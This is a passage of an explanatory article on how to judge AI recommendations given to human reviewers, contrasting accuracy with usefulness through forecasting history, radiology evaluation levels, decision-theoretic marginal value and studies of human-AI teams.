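# Accuracy and usefulness as standards for judging AI recommendations to human reviewers

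## What accuracy and usefulness mean when a person makes the decision

Many AI systems advise a person who makes the final decision. They comment on proposed changes to computer code, review scientific papers, check factual claims, report security flaws and mark suspicious areas on medical scans. Their advice can be judged by its accuracy and its usefulness. Accuracy is how well the advice agrees with the facts, regardless of who reads it. Usefulness is how much it helps the person who receives it and improves their decision. Accurate advice is often useful, but a true remark can also waste the person's time. A mistaken remark can be useful if it leads them to a fault that nobody had noticed.

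A recommendation is any output that a model gives a human reviewer, whether it is a verdict, a comment, a flagged problem, a score or a piece of selected evidence. The reviewer is always the person who receives the recommendation and makes the decision, even when the software is called a "review tool".

When a defendant never answers a lawsuit, a court can rule for the plaintiff by default, but someone has to check that the plaintiff's papers meet the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for this work, which includes checking details such as the date of the last payment and the debtor's address. The researchers scored participants working alone, the assistant working alone, and participants working with the assistant. Participants with the assistant consistently improved on the unaided baseline by more than the assistant alone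 did. This result is called complementarity, which means that the reviewer and the model do better together than either does alone.

An accurate model does not guarantee good decisions by the reviewer who uses it, because the outcome also depends on when the reviewer follows its recommendations. Over-reliance is following a recommendation when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one when it is right. A reviewer prone to both can do worse with a good model than without one. Dyevre (2026) therefore separates three questions in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts: whether a risk score predicts what defendants go on to do, whether it predicts better than a judge, and how seeing it changes judges' decisions. The evidence so far suggests that seeing the score has modest effects at most on those decisions.

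### Accuracy and its measures

To score a recommendation, an evaluator must compare it with ground truth, the answer the evaluator treats as correct. Ground truth might be a list of known faults in a program, a biopsy result, or the observed weather.

Suppose a review tool checks 200 functions (named blocks of code that each do one job), and ten of them contain a fault. The tool flags twelve functions, six of them correctly. It has therefore raised six false alarms, missed four faulty functions and correctly passed over 184 sound ones. Accuracy, in the narrow sense, is the share of all 200 judgments that are right, (6 + 184) / 200, or 95 percent. Precision is the share of flagged problems that are real, 6 / 12, or 50 percent. Recall is the share of real problems that the tool flags, 6 / 10, or 60 percent.

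The 95 percent is weak evidence that the tool is useful, because a tool that never flagged anything would also be right about 190 of the 200 functions. The same problem arose in 1884, when J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of his experimental tornado forecasts. In *The Finley Affair*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1996) reconstructed the figures. Of Finley's 2,803 forecasts, 96.6 percent were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have scored 98.2 percent. Finley had forecast a tornado 100 times and been right 28 times, and he had missed 23 other tornadoes. His precision was therefore 28 percent and his recall 55 percent. These two figures describe his forecasts much more informatively than accuracy does, and they were arguably respectable for 1884.

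A model's stated confidence is calibrated if the things it rates 90 percent likely turn out true about 90 percent of the time. Half of the review tool's twelve flags are real, so the tool is calibrated on them if it labels each one "50 percent likely". If it labels each one "90 percent likely" instead, its precision and recall don't change, but a reviewer who trusts that number will check too little.

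Errors in the ground truth carry over into all of these measures. Finley warned that his 800-odd reporting stations were too few to cover the territory, so some of his apparent false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that no station reported. The code example has the same weakness. If one of the six "false alarms" is a real fault missing from the evaluator's list, the evaluator has wrongly penalized the tool for reporting it. The tool's true precision is then 7 / 12 and its true recall is 7 / 11.

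Precision and recall also count each problem once, however serious it is, and better ground truth does not fix this. A tool might post thirty comments on a code change, all of them true. Twenty-nine concern spacing, variable names and missing documentation, and one concerns the program writing users' passwords to a log file. Without the password comment, precision would still be 100 percent, and recall would fall only from 30/30 to 29/30. Evaluators can correct for this by weighting problems by seriousness. According to Murphy, H. H. Clayton proposed such weighting for weather forecasts in 1891, even if the weights had to be somewhat arbitrary.

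Weights would penalize the tool for leaving out the password comment, but not for listing it thirtieth, where a reviewer who stops after ten will never see it. The counts also leave out the time and effort a reviewer spends reading each recommendation and checking whether it is right, which even true comments require.

### Three things people call usefulness

"Useful" is a looser word than "accurate", and researchers measure at least three different things under that name.

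Rated usefulness is how useful people say a recommendation was, which is easy to collect with a survey. Its weakness is that reviewers never see the decision they would have made without help. High ratings also don't necessarily mean that the advice had much influence. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, yet only 13.8 percent of committee members reported that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

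Acceptance rate is the share of recommendations that people act on. Software can log it automatically, but it counts harmful acceptances the same as helpful ones. Suppose a reviewer working alone gets 85 cases in 100 right, and a model gets 75 right. If the reviewer comes to trust the model completely, the acceptance rate is 100 percent, but the reviewer now gets only 75 right. Acceptance rate also favors trivial suggestions, such as spelling corrections, because accepting them is easier than arguing about them.

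Decision benefit is how much better the reviewer's decisions are with the recommendation than without it. In the example just given, it is minus ten cases in 100. A hospital or software company presumably cares about this most, but it is the hardest of the three to measure, because it requires a comparison with unaided decisions and ground truth for telling good decisions from bad ones. Decision benefit is often a difference in the reviewer's accuracy rather than the model's.

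Usefulness also depends on what the reviewer already knew. A recommendation's marginal value is what it could add to that knowledge if the reviewer used it perfectly. Decision theory defines this value exactly. A warning about a fault the reviewer has already spotted has no marginal value, however serious the fault.

### Correct, wrong, useful, useless

Accuracy and usefulness can combine in four ways. The invented comments below all concern one function, which lets customers of an online shop download their invoices. Its one serious fault is that it never checks that the invoice belongs to the customer asking for it.

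| | Useful | Useless |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | "Any logged-in customer can download any other customer's invoice by changing the number in the request." The reviewer confirms this in a minute and blocks the change. | "This function has no comment describing what it returns." True, but the reviewer's decision stays the same. |
| **Wrong** | "An attacker could slip database commands into the invoice number." The database library already prevents this. While checking, the reviewer reads the query closely and sees that it never mentions the customer. | "This function will crash if the request contains no invoice number." Another part of the program rejects such requests first. The reviewer spends twenty minutes establishing that. |

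The comment about a crash is the familiar kind of failure. The reviewer has to do all the work of checking it. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have complained about having to check AI-written reports of security flaws that did not exist.

The comment about database commands is harder to classify because it misdescribed the danger but correctly located it in the database query. Whether it counts as accurate depends on whether the diagnosis or the location is scored. Some of its success was surely luck, since a tool that pointed at random lines would also sometimes send a reviewer to the right place. A tool deserves credit for such hits only if it produces them more often than random pointing would, and often enough to justify the time reviewers spend on false alarms. Flawed output may also be useful in fact-checking, where *Human-AI Complementarity*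 (2025) raised the possibility that visible errors in an assistant's reasoning could help a person reach the right verdict.

A comment's place in the table can also change. The correct warning about other customers' invoices moves to the useless column if the reviewer had already seen the problem, or if the comment arrives after the change has gone live. The warning is still accurate, because accuracy depends only on the comment and the code, but usefulness also depends on the reviewer and the timing.

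### The same distinction in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters also advise people who then decide for themselves, so they had reason to think about this long before AI. In 1890 a writer named Nichols argued, about the American forecasts, that "the proper test of the service is its value to the community". As Murphy recounts, Nichols also saw that this test required comparing the decisions people made with the official forecast with those they would have made from experience and a look at the sky.

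Murphy's *What Is a Good Forecast* (1993) is the standard modern statement of what makes a forecast good. He argued that disputes about good and bad forecasts persisted partly because people meant different things by "good", and he distinguished three meanings. Consistency is the match between a forecast and what the forecaster believes. Quality is the match between forecasts and the weather that follows. Value is the additional benefit, economic or otherwise, that decision makers get from using the forecast. Brooks and Doswell (1996) restate the scheme and define value as benefits "(or losses)", so it can be negative.

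Quality and value correspond closely to accuracy and decision benefit. The online guide *Forecast verification* gives an example of each without the other. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is almost always right but helps almost nobody. A computer model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores poorly on most standard measures, but may be very valuable to the forecaster writing the public warning.

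Murphy also argued that the relationship between a forecast's quality and its value is nonlinear and may not even be monotonic, meaning that a forecast can improve on a quality score and become worth less to a user. He said this can happen when people ignore that quality has many aspects. For example, suppose a fruit grower has to decide when to protect a crop from frost. Over ten nights, eight are warm and two are near freezing. One forecast is off by one degree every night. Another is off by two degrees on the warm nights and exactly right on the cold ones. The first has the smaller average error, 1.0 degrees against 1.6, but the second is more useful to the grower because only the cold nights call for a decision.

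Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, found this kind of gap between forecast quality and decision value in current systems. They compared a conventional weather model with a machine-learning one on simulated decisions about frost protection, heat protection and how much wind power to promise to the grid. Better forecast scores did not reliably lead to better decisions, and the ranking of the two models could change even between similar tasks. The researchers used plausible invented costs rather than those of real farmers or power companies. Human error cannot explain the gap, because the simulated decision maker always chose the action with the lowest expected cost under the forecast.

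Even an accurate forecast can fail to help the person who receives it. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026), on forecasts for small farmers, observes that a forecast meant to guide the choice of seed has to arrive when the farmer is buying it, and that a farmer who takes a high probability of rain to mean a large quantity of rain may be worse off for having heard the forecast. It proposes that forecasters should be able to name at least one important decision that their forecast would change. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) notes that researchers often neglect a forecast's value to its users because many people assume it follows from quality, and the benchmark itself measures only consistency and quality.

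### A ladder from image to patient

Medical researchers drew the distinction separately. Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The Efficacy of Diagnostic Imaging*, sorted the evidence for a scanning technology into six levels, from the technical quality of the image to the costs and benefits for society. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, adapted these levels to AI software that reads scans.

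| Level | What a study examines | Typical measure for AI software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical quality | Error rate, reproducibility |
| 2 | Diagnostic accuracy | Share of diseased and of healthy cases the software gets right alone |
| 3 | Diagnostic thinking | Radiologists' performance with and without the software |
| 4 | Treatment decisions | Changes in treatment or follow-up examinations |
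| 5 | Patient outcomes | Survival, illness, quality of life |
| 6 | Society | Cost for each year of healthy life gained |

Fryback and Thornbury held that success at each level is logically necessary, but not sufficient, for success at the levels above it. For example, a doctor may learn nothing new from a perfectly accurate scan, or may learn something new about a disease she cannot treat.

It is less clear that accuracy is necessary for usefulness, since a wrong comment exposed the invoice fault and a forecast that misplaced thunderstorms still helped the forecaster. Both counterexamples are somewhat weaker when we consider what the accuracy score measured. The thunderstorm forecast was right about the region and wrong about the spot, so a score that allowed for some displacement would have rated it well. The choice of score also mattered for the tornado forecasts of June 1885, which one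 critic rated at 21 percent by counting hits only inside fixed districts and another rated at 49 percent by giving partial credit according to distance. So the ladder does not hold for every recommendation, but it probably holds for a system over many cases, provided the accuracy study scores the part of the output that people use.

Most research covers only the lower levels of the ladder. Antonissen and colleagues examined the published evidence for 173 AI radiology products certified for sale in Europe. Of the 421 papers added since an earlier count in 2020, 57 percent tested diagnostic accuracy, and about 24 percent tested effects on diagnostic thinking or a higher level, roughly the same share as before. By March 2023, 31 percent of the products had at least one paper at these higher levels, and 34 percent had no peer-reviewed evidence. A later adaptation of the ladder, the *Radiology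 AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)*, adds a seventh level for the software's value in the particular hospital that uses it, because a benefit shown in one institution may not appear in another.

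## What decision theory says about the worth of a recommendation

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, defines usefulness exactly by starting from an ideal reviewer. This reviewer knows how common each kind of case is, how often the model errs on it, and how the model's errors relate to the reviewer's own. The ideal reviewer always makes the decision with the lowest expected loss. No such reviewer exists, but no real reviewer with the same information could do better on average, so the ideal reviewer's results show how much the advice is worth, regardless of the skill of the person using it.

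### Value and marginal value

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of information by the loss it avoids. A loss is a number for how bad a decision turned out to be, such as 1 for blocking a sound code change and 20 for approving a dangerous one. With no information about individual cases, the ideal reviewer would have to treat them all alike, and would choose whichever decision has the lowest expected loss. A signal S is anything the reviewer can observe before deciding. Its value v(S) is the largest cut in expected loss that it allows:

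v(S) = lowest expected loss without S − lowest expected loss with S

This value cannot be negative, because the reviewer can always ignore the signal.

Now let H stand for what the reviewer already knows and A for the model's recommendation. The value v(A) is what the recommendation would be worth to someone who knew nothing else about the case. What it adds for this reviewer is its marginal value:

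v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H)

The marginal value of a recommendation, v(A|H), is the value of having both the recommendation and the information the reviewer already had, minus the value of that information alone. Testing a model by itself gives evidence only about v(A), the value of the recommendation on its own. Amin and colleagues prove that v(A) can be a very poor guide to marginal value, because the ratio v(A|H)/v(A) can take any value from zero upwards, depending on the problem.

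A model that detects the same things in an X-ray as an expert radiologist may be valuable to a novice and worth almost nothing to the expert. A new version of the model might score much better and still be of little use to the expert, if it improved only on cases the expert already gets right.

Amin and colleagues illustrate the high end with a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and a model each flag 70 percent of ill patients and 1 percent of healthy ones, and their errors are independent. If one flags a patient and the other's opinion is unknown, the chance of disease is only 6.5 percent, because healthy patients far outnumber ill ones. If both flag the patient, the chance rises to 83.1 percent.

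To turn these probabilities into values, suppose that treating a healthy patient is exactly as bad as failing to treat an ill one, so that treatment makes sense above 50 percent. The doctor alone would never treat anyone, and neither would the model, so v(H) and v(A) are both zero. Among 100,000 patients, however, the two together flag 49 of the 100 ill ones and about 10 of the healthy ones. Treating those 59 people reduces the number of errors from 100 to 61. All of that gain is the marginal value of a model that is worthless by itself. (With v(A) at exactly zero the ratio is undefined, but lowering the treatment threshold to just under 6.5 percent makes v(A) tiny and the ratio very large.)

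Researchers can also estimate marginal value from a record of people's unaided decisions, the model's output and the right answers. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) train one statistical predictor on the human decisions alone and a second on the human decisions together with the model's output. Their estimate is the difference between the payoffs an ideal decision maker would get using each predictor.

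They tested the idea on 421 people who guessed house prices, first alone and then with a model's estimate. The two models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3 and 14.5 percent. One used only the four features of a house that participants could understand. The other also used two features that the researchers had disguised from participants, and its estimated marginal value, measured in squared error, was about 1.8 times as high. This second model helped only slightly more, reducing participants' errors by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the first. The gap was wide (6.9 against 5.3) only among participants who also saw which features gave the model information that people lacked. Marginal value therefore distinguished the more helpful model when accuracy could not, although the researchers had deliberately built this difference into the models.

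### Blackwell's theorem

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for everybody. A signal is a garbled version of another if someone could produce it from the other by adding random noise or leaving things out. He proved, in what is now called Blackwell's theorem, that an ideal reviewer does at least as well with the original as with the garbled version, whatever the decision and the losses. Conversely, if one signal is at least as good as another for every possible decision, the other must be a garbled version of it.

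Discarding a recommendation leaves a reviewer with only their own knowledge, so that knowledge alone is a garbled version of the knowledge and recommendation together. A free recommendation therefore never harms an ideal reviewer on average, however inaccurate the model. An ideal reviewer ignores a model whose output is pure noise and reverses the answers of a model that is wrong on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions.

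The converse implies that when neither of two models is a garbled version of the other, some users will be better off with the first and others with the second. This is usually the case with real models. A single accuracy score ranks the two models the same way for every user, so its ranking will be wrong for some of them. Of the two frost forecasts, for example, the one with the larger average error was better for the fruit grower.

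The theorem assumes that the advice requires no time, effort or money and that the reviewer uses it perfectly. The first assumption is usually false in review work, because somebody has to read the recommendation and check whether it is right.

### What checking does to the value of a comment

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer that OpenAI trained to comment on proposed changes. They wanted it to make comments that maximize this quantity:

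P(correct) × cost saved − checking cost − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that the comment is right. The cost saved is the trouble avoided by acting on a correct comment. The reviewer incurs the checking cost whether the comment is right or wrong. A false alarm does further damage, for instance when someone starts to repair sound code.

Suppose that checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. Three comments then compare as follows, in minutes.

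| Comment | Chance it is right | Saved if right | Calculation | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A probable bug | 80% | 60 | 0.8 × 60 − 5 − 0.2 × 10 | 41 |
| A spelling mistake | 100% | 1 | 1 × 1 − 5 − 0 × 10 | −4 |
| A possible disaster | 30% | 600 | 0.3 × 600 − 5 − 0.7 × 10 | 168 |

Ranking the comments by their chance of being right gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by net benefit. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about style, saying that a correct comment can have negative value, such as one pointing out a typo in a comment in somebody's personal research notebook.

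Rearranging the formula shows that, with these figures, a comment is worth making only if its chance of being right exceeds 15 / (minutes saved + 10). That threshold is 21 percent for the probable bug and 2.5 percent for the possible disaster. For a comment that would save less than 5 minutes, the threshold is above 100 percent, so the comment is not worth making even if it is certain to be right.

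Trębacz and colleagues nevertheless chose to favor precision over recall, because people stop using a noisy tool and then miss the real problems it finds. A false alarm therefore also takes away some of the benefit of every later comment. One can add this loss to the time a false alarm wastes, but in the example it would have to be very large to change the decision. The probable bug stops being worth reporting when the total loss from a false alarm reaches 215 minutes, and the possible disaster only when it reaches 250. So the formula supports strictness about minor comments much more than it supports silence about unlikely disasters. The researchers call their balance an "opinionated guess" and let developers instruct the tool to report anything from only the most critical and certain problems to as many as possible.

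The formula's result is reliable only if its inputs are accurate. If the tool gives the possible disaster a 30 percent chance but such comments are right only 2 percent of the time, the net benefit is −2.8 minutes instead of 168. The cost saved must also be marginal, so two comments on the same fault save its cost only once. Finally, the formula assumes that the 5-minute check always shows whether a comment is correct, and that the reviewer then acts on every correct comment and rejects every wrong one.

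### What real reviewers lose

Real reviewers do not always reach the right conclusion from the evidence. Amin and colleagues show that the benefit a reviewer gets from a recommendation is its marginal value minus a penalty for using it imperfectly. The penalty is the expected distance between the reviewer's decision and the ideal one. When the penalty exceeds the marginal value, the reviewer would have done better without the advice. The result holds for squared error and a family of similar losses. It assumes that the reviewer made perfect use of their own knowledge before the advice arrived, which favors the unaided reviewer in the comparison.

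People can fail to use much of the information in a recommendation. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which people judged whether videos were deepfakes. They measured how much of the available information an ideal observer could recover from each set of judgments. The model's predictions contained about 65 percent of it, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15 percent. After people saw the predictions, their judgments contained about 30 percent, less than half as much as the predictions did.

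The earlier paper *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides this kind of loss into two parts. One part comes from following the model too often or too seldom overall, and the other from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose a reviewer and a model disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the model is right in 70 of them. If the reviewer sides with the model in 70 cases chosen more or less at random, the reviewer gets about 58 right (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30).

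The cause of the reviewer's shortfall depends on what the reviewer could have known. If nothing about the cases shows who is right, the best policy is to follow the model every time and get 70 right. The reviewer got 12 fewer right, entirely from trusting the model too little. But if careful reading would have shown who was right in each case, the ideal reviewer would have followed the model in 70 cases and got all 100 right. The actual reviewer followed the model just as often, but got 42 fewer right by failing to tell good advice from bad.

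A reviewer can therefore be counted as over-relying on the model even when nobody with the same information could have done better. If a reviewer sensibly follows the model in all 100 cases because nothing tells them apart, and the model is wrong in 30, a case-by-case count records 30 instances of over-reliance. The method requires the reviewer's own judgment from before they saw the advice, and its ideal reviewer can only choose between that judgment and the model's, not combine them into a third answer.

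### Counting the same evidence twice

Reviewers can misuse advice by counting the same evidence twice, an error with a well-developed theory. A reviewer might see something suspicious in an image and feel much surer when the model flags it too. The added confidence is reasonable if the model used separate evidence, but not if it relied on the same feature. Economists call this error "correlation neglect" and have found it in experiments on how people form beliefs and make financial decisions.

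In the case of the rare disease, suppose the doctor and the model now always flag the same patients because they read the scan in the same way. The second flag adds nothing, so a patient with both still has a 6.5 percent chance of disease. A doctor who takes the flags to be independent believes the chance is 83.1 percent and starts treatment. Among 100,000 patients, this doctor treats 1,069 people, 999 of them healthy, and misses 30 who are ill. Errors rise from 100 without the model to 1,029 with it. The model is as accurate as it was when its advice cut the errors to 61, and the only change is how much its evidence overlaps with the doctor's.

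Amin and colleagues study intermediate amounts of overlap with a model of estimation. A reviewer estimates an unknown quantity, and the loss is the squared error. The world contains many small, independent clues with normally distributed noise. The reviewer has seen some of them and the AI has seen others, and each reports an average. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the reviewer already has. The strength of a signal is the inverse of its variance, so more clues make a stronger signal. Let p be the strength of what everyone knows beforehand, h that of the reviewer's evidence and m that of the AI's, and let T = p + h + m. A reviewer who treats all the clues as separate has this expected loss:

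1/T + 2λm/T²

The first term is the loss with no overlap, and the second is the loss that overlap adds. The reviewer alone has a loss of 1/(p + h), and the AI alone has a loss of 1/(p + m). The AI's advice reduces the reviewer's loss only if m is greater than (p + h)(2λ − 1). This threshold is negative when the overlap is below one half, so even the weakest AI helps. With more overlap than that, an AI whose m is below the threshold increases the reviewer's loss.

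The table applies Amin and colleagues' formulas to three amounts of overlap, with p and h both set to 1.

| Overlap | Weak AI | Middling AI | Strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below 0.5), e.g. 0.45 | Reviewer with AI does best | Reviewer with AI does best | AI alone does best, once m exceeds 1.55 |
| Intermediate (0.5 to 0.75), e.g. 0.67 | Reviewer alone does best | Reviewer with AI does best, for m between 0.68 and 1.10 | AI alone does best |
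| High (above 0.75), e.g. 0.85 | Reviewer alone does best | No range in which the reviewer with AI does best | AI alone does best, once m exceeds 1 |

An ideal reviewer would gain from the AI in every row of the table. The harm to the neglectful reviewer is smaller than it may look from the table. Compared with working alone, the worst possible AI raises the loss by about 2 percent at an overlap of 0.67, 7 percent at 0.85, and 12.5 percent at complete overlap. The harm was much greater in the disease example because a treatment threshold turns a false belief into a wrong action, whereas here a false belief only shifts an estimate slightly.

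The right-hand column has attracted more attention because it seems to mean that a strong enough AI should always decide alone. That conclusion depends on reviewers never learning to allow for the overlap, and on the overlap staying the same as AI improves. Amin and colleagues derive the second condition by assuming that a better AI draws more clues at random from a fixed pool. Training a model specifically on what reviewers miss, as Amin and colleagues recommend, would break that assumption.

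Nine months later, the same six researchers extended their model and tested it on real answers. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the reviewer can discount the AI's evidence as well as double-count it. The two errors can offset each other, because a reviewer who gives the AI little weight also gives little weight to the evidence counted twice. If the reviewer ignores the overlap completely, a weak AI harms the reviewer only if the overlap exceeds 1 − trust/2, where trust is 1 for a reviewer who applies no discount. With full trust, the limit is again one half.

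Their data came from online workers who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two 2024 models, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Accuracy rose from 61 to 82 percent with the AI. The workers gave the AI's evidence only about 0.29 of the weight an ideal reviewer would have given it. At that level of trust, the AI would do harm only if the overlap reached about 86 percent, and the estimated overlaps were 7 percent for GPT-4o and 13 percent for Llama-3.1-8b. The data also ruled out complete neglect of the overlap, though they could not show how much of it people noticed.

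Workers in this test lost accuracy mainly by trusting the model too little, though even that depended on the model. GPT-4o alone was right 88 percent of the time, against 85 percent for workers using it. A simulated rule that weighed the two answers better would have recovered 2.6 points of accuracy. The same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers who had Llama, apparently because they could read Llama's reasoning and the rule had no access to it. Kong and colleagues therefore conclude that correlation neglect matters less in practice than the theory might suggest, at least on quiz questions. A radiologist and a model looking at the same scan presumably overlap far more than 13 percent, so these estimates are not a reliable guide to that case.

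### Advice that stops a valuable search

Advice can make decisions worse even when the reviewer combines all the evidence perfectly. Reviewers usually investigate a case themselves, and a recommendation can change how much investigation seems worthwhile. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) analyzes a reviewer who receives advice, decides how much more information to gather, and then acts.

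Their main example is a doctor who has to choose whether to treat a patient. Withholding treatment always has a payoff of zero.

| Type of patient | Share of patients | Payoff from treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 10% | +3 |
| Low-risk | 30% | +1 |
| Treatment is harmful | 60% | −3 |

The doctor can run tests, and tests that remove more uncertainty cost more. Without AI, testing is worthwhile. The resulting decisions have an average payoff of 0.364 and the tests cost 0.244, which leaves a net payoff of 0.120.

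Now the doctor gets a model that identifies every severe patient and never raises a false alarm. The doctor treats the flagged patients at once, for an average payoff of 0.1 × 3 = 0.300. Of the unflagged patients, one third are low-risk and two thirds would be harmed by treatment, so treating them all would be a mistake. Testing them would gain only a payoff of 1 for each low-risk patient found, which is no longer enough to justify testing. The doctor therefore stops testing, and the low-risk patients go untreated. The payoff from decisions falls from 0.364 to 0.300, or by 17.6 percent.

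The model's precision and recall for severe cases are both 100 percent, and the doctor has made no mistake. The doctor also saves the cost of the tests and so ends up better off, with 0.300 instead of 0.120. Whether this counts as harm depends on whose benefit one measures. Chen and colleagues judge decisions before subtracting the cost of the search, on the grounds that reviewers often bear this cost privately while the decision affects other people. A hospital that pays for the tests might reasonably prefer the new arrangement, but the low-risk patients would not.

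The same researchers prove that this cannot happen when there are only two possible states of the world, such as "faulty" and "sound". The proof depends on how decision quality varies with the reviewer's starting belief, allowing for whatever search the reviewer finds worthwhile at each belief. Advice replaces the starting belief with one of several possible beliefs that average out to it. Suppose the graph of decision quality against belief is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never runs below it. Then the average quality over the new beliefs is at least as high as the quality at the old one, so no advice can do harm. If the graph is not convex, some yes-or-no signal will do harm.

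With two states, belief is a single number, such as the probability of a fault. Each available decision gives a straight line on the graph, and a reviewer who does not search gets the quality on the highest line at their current belief. The curve formed by the highest lines is always convex. Where a search is worthwhile, the reviewer can be thought of as searching until the belief reaches one of two stopping points, and average quality follows the straight line between them. Replacing parts of a convex curve with such lines leaves it convex, so advice cannot do harm. With three states, the possible beliefs fill a triangle, and advice can then move the reviewer to a part of it where searching is no longer worthwhile, as it did with the doctor.

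The proof covers any set of decisions and payoffs, but it assumes that the reviewer gets the advice without effort and before searching, that the reviewer updates beliefs correctly, and that the effort of a search equals the uncertainty it is expected to remove, on some fixed measure of uncertainty. It also assumes that only the two states matter. This is rarely true in code review, because a change can be faulty in many ways. A tool that reliably finds one kind of fault might lead a sensible reviewer to stop looking for the others.

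Advice can also do harm by changing how a reviewer divides attention. Chen and colleagues give an example of triage into four categories, three with high stakes and one routine. The advice makes the routine category look more likely, so the reviewer shifts attention towards it, and decision quality falls by only about 0.6 percent. Using Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, they show that this harm cannot occur when a correct classification is worth the same in every category, or when there are only three categories.

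Whenever a harmful signal exists, one can construct a series of increasingly informative signals along which decision quality first falls and then rises. Early in the series, a more informative signal leads the reviewer to search less, but it isn't informative enough to replace the lost search. The final signal reveals everything, so no search is needed. Blackwell's theorem still holds for an ideal reviewer whose other information stays the same, but here the signal changes what other information the reviewer collects.

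### Training a model for the team

If the worth of a recommendation depends on what the reviewer does with it, a developer could train a model for the result that the model and reviewer achieve together. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) were among the first to try this, in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, and they answered the title's question with "No". In the published version (2021), they softened the answer to "not necessarily" and argued that predictable performance may be worth slightly lower accuracy.

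In their set-up, a reviewer sees the model's answer with a stated confidence, and either accepts it or solves the case personally. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one costs b points. Solving the case costs a further k points of effort, and the reviewer who does so is right with probability a. The objective, called team utility, is the average number of points. A rational reviewer who takes the stated confidence at face value accepts the answer when

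confidence ≥ a − k/(1 + b)

In the main experiments, a reviewer who solved a case was always right (a = 1) but lost half a point for solving it (k = 0.5). Reviewers lost one point for a mistake (b = 1). The threshold was therefore 75 percent, and each case a reviewer solved was worth half a point.

A more accurate model can be less useful to a reviewer, as two hypothetical models show. The first is 74 percent accurate and reports the same uncertainty about every answer. The reviewer accepts none of its answers, solves all 100 cases, and earns 50 points. The second is 68 percent accurate overall. It is right on 95 percent of 40 easy cases and half of the other 60, and its stated confidence separates the two groups. The reviewer accepts the 40 confident answers, which earn 38 − 2 = 36 points, and solves the other 60 cases for 30 more, for a total of 66. The second model makes more errors, but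 nearly all of them are in the cases the reviewer solves without its help.

Bansal and colleagues trained models directly for team utility and compared them with models trained in the usual way for accuracy. They used two artificial datasets and four real ones, which covered credit, loan risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. They measured both expected utility, which assumes the model's stated probabilities are correct, and empirical utility, which counts the points the reviewer would actually have earned.

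On the real datasets, with two types of model for each, expected utility rose in six of the eight comparisons, usually with some loss of accuracy, but empirical utility fell in all eight. On the dataset of hospital deaths, the simpler model's expected utility rose from 0.694 to 0.760 while its empirical utility fell from 0.800 to 0.765. On one of the credit datasets, training produced a model with low confidence in all its predictions, so the simulated reviewer solved every case alone and earned exactly half a point each time, compared with 0.575 for the accurate model.

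These results support the principle more strongly than the method. The artificial examples show that a less accurate model can be the better teammate, and on one of them both kinds of utility rose. But the training did not produce such a model from real data. An exhaustive search through simple models with two inputs showed the same mismatch between expected and actual points, so poor optimization was not the whole explanation. No people took part, and the simulated reviewers were rational, equally good at every case, and willing to accept the model's confidence scores.

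Later work relaxes some of this. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) adds the idea that reviewers judge a model by the cases they feel sure about. In its simulation, reviewers ignore the model when they are confident, and when they are unsure they follow it with a probability that falls each time it contradicts them on a case they feel sure about. A model can therefore lose influence by being right when a reviewer is confident but wrong.

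They tested this on pictures of everyday objects, which people recognize easily, and of dog breeds, which people often confuse. The simulated reviewers had error patterns estimated from 4,644 human judgments. Working alone, they were right 65.1 percent of the time.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of reviewer with model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree with confident reviewers | 61.7% | 60.7% |
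| Trained for the result of the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two specialized models, with a rule for choosing between them | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Training the model for the team lowered its own accuracy by almost 5 points and raised the team's by almost 2, this time measured in actual correct answers and not only expected ones. People did worse with the model trained to agree with them than they did alone, because they trusted it and it was poor at the cases where they needed help. The best result came from combining a model trained to agree with people on the cases they feel sure about with another trained to be right on the rest. That combination was also by far the most accurate system on its own, so its success is not evidence that accuracy has to be sacrificed. The simulated reviewers followed the researchers' own theory of trust, and the gains would shrink or disappear if real reviewers did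 not.

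## What controlled experiments with known answers show

Most of the reviewers in the theory above are mathematical ideals or simulations, but controlled experiments use real people, who judge cases whose answers the researchers already know. Some people see the model's recommendations and others don't, or people see them for only some cases. The decision benefit is the difference in accuracy between judgments made with the recommendations and those made without them. Researchers usually decide at random who gets the recommendations, so that the most able participants don't all end up in one group.

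### How the comparison works

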